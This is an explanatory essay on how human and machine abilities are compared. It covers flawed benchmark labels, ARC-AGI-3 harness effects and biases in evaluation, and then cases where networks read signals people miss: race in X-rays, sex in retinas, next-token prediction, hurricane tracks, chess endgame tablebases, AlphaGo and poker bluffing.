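Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have relabelled twice. By one relabelling, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% of the labels on images that all 66 of Guo's classifiers missed. Only 11% of those missed images were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what the builder of a hard test wants.

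The effect is avoidable. The builders of one such test, ImageNet-A, had people pick out clear images after the screening, and its label error rate is about 10%, no higher than ImageNet's. Bad labels also don't always change the conclusion. When Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard against corrected labels, the best model's accuracy changed by one percentage point.

In physics the correction was far larger. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check questions that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently got wrong. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered P/(3√6), which equals the key's √6P/18, but the grading program gave it no marks. On three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 failures and blamed the question, the key or the grader for 148 of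 them and the model for four. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that experts wrote to be very hard, the correction raised the model's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

The second figure is probably somewhat too high. It covers only the 116 questions that remained out of 202, and on this benchmark the experts checked only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any faulty answer key that happened to agree with the model. Still, the original scores suggested that the best models struggle with advanced physics mainly because of errors in the marking.

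### The AI effect

People also tend to discount a machine's success by reclassifying a task as mere computation once a program can do it. Researchers call this the AI effect, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler is remembered for the quip that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Moravec, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, pictures human abilities as a landscape and computing as a slowly rising flood. The flood first covered the lowlands, which were arithmetic and rote memory. When Moravec wrote, it had reached the foothills, which included chess and theorem proving, and "our outposts there are contemplating retreat".

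People who play chess well tend to have planning and concentration skills that are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue played well but could do almost nothing else, so it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general ability in a machine. But that is no reason to deny that the machine was good at chess, or to take chess off the list of tasks where machines beat people.

ARC Prize openly releases harder editions of its ARC-AGI benchmark as models improve. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim as measuring the "residual gap" between present AI and a system that could learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) says the next edition, which the organisation hopes to launch in early 2027, will concentrate on tasks that need new ideas. This is a sensible way to find the remaining weaknesses, but anyone who looks only at the newest edition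 will usually see machines losing.

### Abilities that the test hides

Anthropocentric bias means judging a machine by human standards that do not fit it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) describe two neglected forms of it. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a test, from competence, what it is able to do under fair conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or may fail despite having it because of nerves. They complain that researchers are quick to allow that a language model may perform well without competence, but slow to allow that it may have competence and still fail.

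One form, which they call *auxiliary oversight*, is overlooking that something incidental to the ability may have caused a failure. One of their examples is sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", in which "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nouns in between. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on hard sentences of this kind. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback for the task, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had faced.

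ARC-AGI-3 provided a much bigger case in 2026. In each of its games, the player gets no rules or stated goal. At each step it receives a 64-by-64 grid of colour codes and a list of legal moves, and it must work out the game by trial. People can solve all the games, but that spring language models could make almost no progress on them.

| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves reasoning |
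|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best verified model | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor showing to the software around it. In the standard set-up, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, and it lost sight of the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of dropping it. With these changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

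*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. ARC Prize has a good reason to use a standard set-up, because it allows companies' models to be compared on equal terms. For a comparison with people, though, the set-up that preserves reasoning seems fairer to me, because human players never have to erase their thoughts between moves.

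Harnesses that supply a method as well as a memory are harder cases because they are closer to coaching. Zeng and colleagues built one that has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened, and use the program to plan. It reached about 99% on the published games with older models.

By either measure, the human lead on this benchmark shrank greatly between July and September. On launch day ARC Prize also reported that GPT-6 Astra had used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, though Constantin notes that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics. ARC Prize could see the model writing down a game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. But the near-perfect scores also relied on preserved reasoning that ARC Prize calls opaque, so the testers could only partly explain the scores.

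### Methods that look wrong

Millière and Rathkopf call the other form *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it gets its results in a different way from people. Suppose a model has learned a general procedure for addition that differs from the one people use, and it correctly solves sums that weren't in its training data. It would be mechanistic chauvinism to conclude that the model can't really add because its procedure is different.

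They see a similar problem in the debate about grammar. Many linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky deny that language models have genuine syntactic competence, because the models are statistical systems trained to predict the next word. Yet there is growing evidence from the models' internals that they represent the hierarchical structure of sentences. If competence means having the machinery that linguists attribute to people, no experiment on a model could count in its favour.

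This bias is a particular problem when judging machines on tasks that humans handle badly. A machine that succeeds where human methods fail is likely to be using some other method, so a judge who accepts only familiar methods will reject the cases that matter most here. An unfamiliar method can also be a bad one. Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the method is robust and general, and a test score alone is often not enough to tell.

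### Clever Hans

The opposite error is to assume that a machine with a high score has the competence a person with that score would have. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, discussed this in a 2025 NeurIPS conference talk, which she wrote up as *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She thinks AI researchers should borrow methods from scientists who study infants and animals, since those scientists also can't rely on their subjects to explain themselves.

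Her first example is Clever Hans, a German horse who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. An official inquiry in 1904 judged his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

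Infant research shows how long such checking can take. In 2007 one group reported that babies preferred a puppet that pushed a climber up a hill to one that pushed it down. Five years later another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top, but only in the helpful scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, babies preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down. The original researchers disputed this, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for either puppet. Mitchell regrets that this kind of back-and-forth is rare in AI.

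She advises designing control experiments for rival explanations, varying the test items, looking for the mechanism, and studying the errors as well as the score. Her group did some of this with ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles, asking people and three models for the rule as well as the answer. When their grids were correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. The models received the colours as numbers, and one model based a rule on the numerical values, which meant nothing in the puzzle and which people never saw.

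Varying the test items can start a new argument about what the test measures. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet. If *b* and *u* change places, for instance, the letter after *t* is *b*. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' grasp of analogy was not robust. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported the models' original success, replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf accept this as at least a possible explanation. Mitchell's own advice suggests settling the argument by testing the counting separately.

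Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz give examples of both mistakes in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*. Early tests suggested that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects, but the moving container had distracted them. Image-recognition networks are sometimes more accurate than people, yet fail on a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice.

### Human mistakes in language models

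Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up human errors. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski tested this in 2023 with trick questions. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Larger models in the GPT-3 family gave the tempting wrong answer more often than smaller ones. The later ChatGPT models mostly avoided it, often by writing out the steps, and they remained fairly accurate even when the researchers prevented them from doing so.

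Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) got a different result for moral choices when they put 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. People often judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm allowed by doing nothing. This omission bias was stronger in the models than in the people. Unlike the people, most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. For example, a model might answer "no" when someone asks whether to report a colleague, and also when they ask whether to keep quiet.

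Cheung and colleagues then compared models before and after the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that the biases probably came from this training. Biases may therefore come from the builders' choices about how an assistant should behave, as well as from human writing. Those choices can strengthen a human bias or add a new one.

Some machine errors come from training on human text but aren't errors that people make. Mitchell describes a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely string of words than when it was a likely one, even though the tasks were otherwise equivalent.

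A model trained on human text may inherit human weak spots as well as escape them. If people often write down a mistake, repeating it helps the model predict their text. Where builders can check answers, as in arithmetic, later training can remove the mistake. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answers to check against, so training is less able to remove the bias. This is my reading of two studies of older models, and it needs testing on current ones.

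### Pictures that people read at a glance

People still have a clear lead on some visual tasks. The best model on *HumanSightBench* in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. It scored 83.4% on telling fine details apart but only 31.7% on grounding, which means matching a description to the right place in a picture. The same model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where it received the games as grids of numbers, a format most people would find very hard to play from.

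*GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can combine scattered cues into a whole shape. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 66.67%, while three models scored between 18.33% and 30%. Two people are a very small sample, and in one of the twelve task families the best model scored 88% against a human average of 71%.

A model that matches people's accuracy may still not see the way they do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) argues that researchers have to test this separately, by checking whether models share the systematic successes and errors that decades of experiments have found in human vision. A model that isn't subject to human visual illusions could be more accurate for that reason.

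When models reason about three-dimensional structures, they show the mixture of strengths and weaknesses that Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people led on 9 of 13 tasks. On one task, about how colours were distributed in a structure, people scored 93.3% and the best frontier model about 6%. On another, an openly available model beat people by 26.7 points. On a third, people scored only 23.3%, and the models scored even lower.

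## Experiments on signals that people cannot read

Some data contain information that people can look at but cannot use. Experimenters can show this by giving people and a machine the same material and comparing their answers. The main objection to such experiments is that the machine may be exploiting an *artefact*, a clue that comes from how people collected the data rather than from what the data describe. Suppose a clinic for men and a clinic for women photograph eyes with different cameras, and one camera adds a slight green tint. A network could then tell men's eyes from women's by the tint alone, much as Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by reading faces. Testing the machine on data from elsewhere gives some protection against this, and testing it on events that have not happened yet gives much more.

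### Race from X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks can predict a patient's race very accurately from X-rays, although radiologists generally believe that X-rays do not show it. Using three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients, they trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported, then tested the networks on patients held back from training.

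Their measure was the area under the curve (AUC). For Black patients, this is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient who is not Black. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network 1. The networks scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Networks tested on X-rays from a different collection than the one they were trained on still scored at least 0.91 for Asian, Black and White patients. Other networks scored 0.81 on mammograms and about 0.92 on neck X-rays.

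The article gives no scores for radiologists on the same images, so the claim that people can't do this rests on professional opinion. The claim is probably right, but without those scores nobody can say how much better the machines do.

To find the cue, the team tried to do the same job with less information.

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index only | 0.52–0.55 |
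| Diagnoses only | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with noise added | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

None of the obvious candidates comes close to explaining the score. A ninth of the picture was usually almost as good as all of it, so the cue is not confined to one place. The network still did better than chance on X-rays shrunk to four by four pixels. The team also filtered out the broad areas of light and dark, keeping only fine detail, until the radiologists among them could not tell that the pictures were X-rays. Networks trained on those pictures still did well. The score did drop in one check, to 0.75, when a network was trained on data with the diseases evenly balanced between groups. That is still well above chance, but it suggests that disease may matter more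 than the other checks imply.

The builders had an accurate classifier but could not say what in the images it relied on. This opacity of mechanism matters in practice because a common proposal for making medical AI fair is to remove whatever reveals a patient's race. Gichoya's team concluded that this may be impossible for medical images because nobody can isolate what to remove.

Because the signal survives in any ninth of the picture, and in sixteen pixels, it looks more like something that affects the whole image, such as the exposure or the processing, than like a feature of the skeleton. Gichoya and colleagues had considered this, but networks trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital site did about as well as before. In two of the three collections, all patients had also gone through the same process in the same places, "presumably independently of race".

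In 2024 William Lotter reported that, in two widely used chest X-ray collections, the technical settings used to take and process an image influence the race that neural networks predict from it. This was partly because the settings were not evenly distributed across racial groups in the hospitals' own data. Correcting for these differences, without using any patient's race, reduced a known bias in which networks too often classify sick patients from under-served groups as healthy.

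The objection from artefacts therefore fits this case better than it fits any other in this section, but Lotter accounted for only part of the signal. A network that relied entirely on the settings would still detect something that radiologists miss. But the settings would reflect a hospital's practices, so the network's success would not be evidence that a patient's body carries a mark that human eyes can't see.

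### Sex from a photograph of the retina

Ophthalmologists often study photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* reports that, in experiments, ophthalmologists could not tell men's retinas from women's in such photographs better than chance. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a neural network trained on nearly 1.8 million images could distinguish them with an AUC of 0.97.

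The result caught the attention of many ophthalmologists, but Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) pointed out in a letter to a journal that after two years nobody had reproduced it. Replications with lower scores soon followed. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) used 175,825 photographs from UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers, and reached 0.93. The team built the network with a tool that requires no coding, so they knew even less about how it worked than builders usually do. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) used 135,667 images from a mixed population of clinic patients and reached 0.80.

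Some of what these networks learned seems to be specific to the data set rather than the eye. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that Korot's network was right about 86.5% of the photographs in its original test but only 78.6% of those from an outside source. Different cameras or different patients could explain the drop, and the two figures alone aren't enough to tell which. Still, 78.6% is far better than the ophthalmologists did. An artefact would also have to correlate with sex to help the network, and it is harder to see why a clinic would photograph men and women differently than why hospitals might image racial groups differently.

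The better reply to the objection is that researchers have found real differences between male and female retinas. One Japanese-led line of work started from measurements that eye doctors already knew how to make, such as the angles of blood vessels and the shape of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, rather than from the networks. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a simple formula combining these measurements reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas were brighter in green and blue, their discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision.

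In 2023, Parsa Delavari, Ipek Oruc and colleagues instead used a network as a source of ideas. They trained it to tell male retinas from female ones, studied images that marked the regions it seemed to rely on, and listed 14 possible differences. Nine held up in a second set of photographs, and five of those held up again in a third. For instance, male retinas had longer blood vessels with more branches, and a darker area around the optic disc. The darker area is consistent with the brighter colours the other group had measured in women.

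Then they taught the features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the doctors did no better than chance, and no better than a group of people with no medical expertise. Afterwards, their scores rose significantly.

This changes what the original experiment shows, because the task may not be inherently hard for people. Ophthalmologists did it badly mostly because nobody had told them what to look for. They had no reason to find out, since the patient is normally sitting in front of them. A doctor can examine ten thousand retinas without getting any feedback on this task, while a network gets feedback on every training example.

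It also shows that opacity can shrink. Researchers got five facts about the human eye out of a network that could not state any of them. They did not get a full account of the network, though. Showing that male vessels have more branches does not show that the network counts branches, and the gap between 0.78 for the known measurements and 0.93 or more for the best networks leaves room for cues that nobody has named. (The figures come from different groups of patients, so the size of that gap is rough.)

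### Guessing the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next *token*, a short piece of text that is often a whole word. People write better than the small models of 2019 did, so it was natural to assume that they also predict better. A widely cited 2020 presentation put people well ahead of GPT-3, but its human figure came from asking people how natural various sentences looked, fitting a curve to the scores of some weak language models, and extending the curve far beyond any of them.

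Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured it directly, in two ways. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the predictor's favourite token is the one that actually comes next. *Perplexity* takes account of how much probability the predictor gave to the right token, whether or not that was the favourite:

perplexity = 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂(probability given to the token that came next)

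A perplexity of 4 means that the predictor was, on average, as unsure as somebody choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better. The two measures can disagree, as with two predictors that face the same three tokens:

| Predictor | Probability given to each correct token | Top-1 accuracy | L | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 1 of 3 | (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2 | 4 |
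| Bold | 1/2, 1/2, 1/1,024 | 2 of 3 | (1 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3 = 4 | 16 |

The bold predictor picks the right token more often, but its perplexity is much higher because it almost ruled out the third one. Training pushes language models towards low perplexity, so accuracy alone may understate how good they are.

In the first experiment, 60 people read random passages from the web one token at a time, guessing each token before seeing the correct one. They made 18,530 guesses in total and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many weights as GPT-3, beat every participant. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, all scored between 26% and 32%.

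Perplexity is harder to measure in people, because nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens. The researchers asked for ratios between probabilities instead. Suppose a language had only three tokens, and somebody thought each of the wrong ones half as likely as the right one. The three ratios to the right token are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which add up to 2, so that person gives the right token a probability of 1/2. With a real vocabulary, the researchers estimated the sum from a small sample of likely tokens picked by another language model. In each round, a player saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, and chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that the first was the real one. The 54 participants had a worse estimated perplexity than GPT-2 small, which was already an old and weak model.

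This second result deserves less weight than the first. Some players found the scoring hard to follow, and perplexity penalizes people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence, as the example of the bold predictor shows. The researchers acknowledge that part of the human score probably reflects this rather than a poor grasp of language.

Two artefacts could have inflated the models' lead. First, the models might have seen the test passages during training, so Shlegeris and colleagues compared the accuracy of three models on text from their training data and on text kept out of it. The scores were almost identical (48.1% and 48.3% for the smallest model), so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. Second, the tokens may favour the models because they split rare words in places where no person would. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed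 considerably, but they could not explain why. This filter also removed many rare names, and wide knowledge of names is one of a model's advantages.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the related doubt that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge than people do. That would spoil the comparison for some purposes, but it is closer to an answer to the question here, since being unable to remember the statistics of the whole web is clearly a human limit. It does make the result less unusual, since the machine would be winning partly by storing more information. The paper also warns that a model can predict well and still plan badly.

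People write better than GPT-2, even though it predicts text better than they do, because a writer needs only one sensible continuation. To predict well, people would have to know how likely every continuation is, including the dull and misspelt ones, and they never practise that.

Nobody looked inside the models, so the experiment does not show how they make their predictions. The reasons for a correct guess are also hard to identify. If a model gives a token a probability of 12% and that token comes next, this single result cannot show that 12% was right and 20% wrong. Checking that requires thousands of guesses taken together. All the models tested are now old, and their successors have had far more text and computing power. Since the smallest model tested already beat all 60 people, people are very unlikely to outperform the newer ones.

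### Hurricane tracks

Hurricane forecasting is an unusually clean test because the outcome has not happened yet when the forecast is published. Google DeepMind has published live forecasts from its model since June 2025, and anyone can compare them with the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts from the two latest snapshots of the world's weather, six hours apart, at points about 28 kilometres from each other. The model combines these with a short list of random numbers to predict the next snapshot, along with the position, strength and size of any cyclone. It then uses that prediction as the latest weather and repeats the step until it reaches 15 days ahead. New random numbers give a different forecast, and the system now produces 1,000 forecasts for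 each storm. It learned from about 20 terabytes of past weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average as good as other models' two-day forecasts, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026).

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) compares the model's forecasts with those made by people for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model's track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days, and it came out ahead at most ranges for the second year in a row. Its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the official ones. The best strength forecasts came from the center's own HCCA, a formula that blends several models and corrects their biases as the season goes on.

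The sample is small. Commander (2026), in *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*, counts only 30 named storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in the whole of 2026, and some came after Lowry's cut-off. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center and a co-author of DeepMind's paper, though the storms' positions are public record. DeepMind's model also did better in the next big test, Hurricane Isaias in October. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models first forecast a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast from the start a track towards the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore.

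The official forecast is itself made with help from machines. The center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025, and in 2026 the center added DeepMind's model to some of the averages they consult. They also have live aircraft and satellite data. Their errors would have been smaller on average if they had copied the model's track every time.

One reason they don't is that they want their forecasts to be steady as well as accurate. A model's projection can change from one run to the next, and Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" theirs. An official who has to decide whether to evacuate a city needs a steady forecast, so the forecasters wait to see whether a shift lasts before they follow it, and they accept some loss of accuracy. In September DeepMind's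 model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast for Hurricane Lowell, near Hawaii, but at first its forecasts also shifted far more. It is unknown how much of the 30% the forecasters gave up on purpose, because the published comparison doesn't record what they privately thought most likely.

This result does not extend to all AI models. The European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were less accurate than the historical average. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

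The objection from artefacts barely applies to the track forecasts, because a quirk in an archive can help a model predict where next week's storm will go only if the quirk reflects something true about the weather. The case is less clear for forecasts of strength. Agencies around the world define a storm's wind speed differently, some averaging over one minute and some over ten, and Alet's team trained and tested on the American figures. Some of a model's score could come from learning how American analysts tend to rate a storm, which would still be useful to an American forecaster but would not be knowledge of hurricanes.

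The people who built the model only partly understand how it succeeds. Meteorologists had thought that forecasting a storm's strength required a very detailed picture of its core, but the model uses points 28 kilometres apart, which is much too coarse for that. A smaller version with points 111 kilometres apart also performs well. Google DeepMind says that this surprised scientists and that explaining it "remains an open research question". A referee whose report appeared with *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* insisted that the model does not reproduce the storm's inner structure at all, and said that it infers the strength statistically from the large-scale weather around the storm. This is plausible, but it leaves open which features of the surrounding weather carry the information.

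Alet and colleagues, who built the system, learned something about how it works by comparing it with a version trained without the storm records. Training on the records improved track forecasts only slightly, and only from about the fifth day onwards, so the system's skill at tracks comes mostly from its skill at forecasting global weather. Forecasts of strength improved mainly because the model outputs a storm's wind speed directly, where older methods read it off a map too coarse to show the peak.

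The hurricane tracks are less opaque than the X-ray result because large-scale winds steer a hurricane, and the model also outputs the winds it predicts. A forecaster who wonders why the track bends north can look for the air current that bends it and judge whether that current is plausible. But she can't follow how the network arrived at those winds. With a conventional model she could, at least in principle, because it calculates them from the equations of fluid motion and heat.

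## The record of chess, Go and poker

Programs can be tested on millions of games of chess, Go and poker, each with fixed rules and an undisputed result, whereas a hurricane season provides only a few dozen storms for testing a forecaster. Artefacts are also much less of a concern than in image recognition, where a program can score well by detecting which camera took the picture.

### Chess endings worked out backwards

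When only a few pieces remain on a chessboard, a computer can play perfectly by looking up the answer in an endgame *tablebase*. This is a table of every possible position with those pieces, which gives the result if both sides play perfectly and the number of moves to get there. The mathematician Richard Bellman proposed the method in 1965. The program starts from checkmate and works backwards:

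1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark every position in which White has a move that leads to a marked position.
4. Mark every position in which Black has at least one legal move and all of Black's moves lead to marked positions.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, one move further from mate each time, until nothing new gets a mark. Then do the same for Black's wins. Everything left over is a draw.

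Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on h7, and Black, to move, has only a king on c8. Black's king can go to b8, where the queen mates it from b7, or to d8, where the queen mates it from d7. The program marked both of those positions at step 3, so it marks this one at step 4. If White's king were on c5 with White to move, White could reach this position by moving the king to c6, and so win in two moves. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the tables for those positions first.

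The chess ending of king and queen against king has fewer than 40,000 arrangements, and White never needs more than ten moves to win. Endgame tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, and the seven-piece positions alone number about 424 trillion.

Endgame tables have corrected some old human judgements. In 1851 the analysts Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz thought that a knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress. The tables show that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves. In a much longer ending, a side with a queen and a knight needs 517 moves against a rook, a bishop and a knight to force the first winning capture, and 545 to force mate. This win would not count in a tournament, where either player could claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through some wins of more than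 200 moves and found the experience eerie. He thought a grandmaster understood them no better than somebody who had learned chess the day before.

Chess endgame tablebases are the clearest case of a system that people understand but whose moves they can't always explain. Programmers know every step of the method, and a second program can check each entry against the entries for positions one move away. But if somebody asks why the king steps left on move 200, the only answer may be that every other move delays the win or gives it up. The evidence for that is a tree of replies too big for anyone to survey.

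The opacity comes from the position, not the method. The same procedure produces the table for king and queen against king, where any beginner can learn that the winning moves drive the lone king to the edge and bring up the other king to help. People can also recover some of the reasons for the moves in harder endings, as the grandmaster John Nunn has done in three books of endgame analysis based on the tables.

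### Move 37 and AlphaZero

Nobody can build such a table for all 32 chess pieces, or for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A program for these games has to evaluate positions that it can't work out to the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo did this by combining a search through likely continuations with neural networks trained first on human games and then on games it played against itself.

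AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move.

That figure measures how unusual the move was, and professionals might play a terrible move just as rarely. AlphaGo won the game, but a single win can't show how much the move contributed. Experts have still come to regard the move as a very strong idea. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main example of knowledge that a machine had and people did not.

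A year later a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. He said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts. Within months that version lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero, which had learned from the rules alone by playing against itself.

The Elo rating system gives an idea of the gap. It predicts a player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, from the difference in ratings:

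expected score of the weaker player = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(difference ÷ 400))

No human Go player has passed a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A difference of 1,285 points means the best human would win about one game in 1,600. This is an extrapolation, because a program can earn such a rating only by playing other programs.

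AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search tries the promising moves, runs the network again on the positions they lead to, and then chooses the move that looks best. Training adjusts the network to better predict the search's choices and the results of the games.

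The builders can therefore print out which continuations the search examined and how it rated them, but not why the network gave those ratings. Researchers have made some progress on this. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that the network's internal activity encodes many human chess concepts, although AlphaZero was trained without human games. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports signs that a chess network can look up to seven moves ahead.

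It can be hard to say why an engine's move is good, even when it clearly is. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests whether language models can explain the choices of Stockfish 18, the highest-rated chess program. A model received four positions that followed from the better of two moves and four that followed from the worse, and had to name a feature that separated them, such as a trapped bishop. Press and Golubev then tested the feature on 24 new positions. Eight followed from the better move, eight followed from the worse, and eight looked like the first group although a later mistake had thrown the advantage away. The score was the lowest of the success rates on these three groups.

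Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. One of its features was that White's queen stood on d1 and Black's on a5. The score rose to 29.6% when the model first collected features that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones. Tossing a coin for each position would average about 35%. That comparison is a little unfair, since a real feature tends to have the same value on similar boards and so can fail on a whole group at once, but it shows how poor the explanations still are.

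Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the improved method 60% of the time, which is within the margin of error of an even split. Press and Golubev also note that their score doesn't test whether Stockfish uses these ideas. A high score would make the reasons for a move less opaque, but Stockfish's mechanism could stay as opaque as before.

### Does fear of losing make people bluff too little?

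Poker adds hidden cards and bluffing, or betting on a bad hand in the hope that the opponent gives up. In 2019 a program called Pluribus became the first to beat elite players at a game with more than two players. Those it beat said afterwards that it bluffed very well and that "no human would ever bet like that".

DW's *No human could do that* (2022) attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. On this account, people are afraid to risk money on a bad hand, and a program has no such fear.

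Bluffing too little can cost a player money. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and a player can bet another $100 or not bet. Her hand is sure to win half the time and sure to lose the other half, and her opponent can't tell which she has. If she bets only on her winning hands, he will learn to fold whenever she bets. She then collects $100 half the time, an average of $50 per hand.

Now suppose she also bets on half of her losing hands. If he always folds, she collects $100 on three hands out of four. If he always calls, she wins $200 on half of all hands and loses $100 on a quarter of them. Her average is $75 either way, so never bluffing costs her $25 a hand. (This is only true against an opponent who adapts. Against somebody who calls every bet, she would do best never to bluff.)

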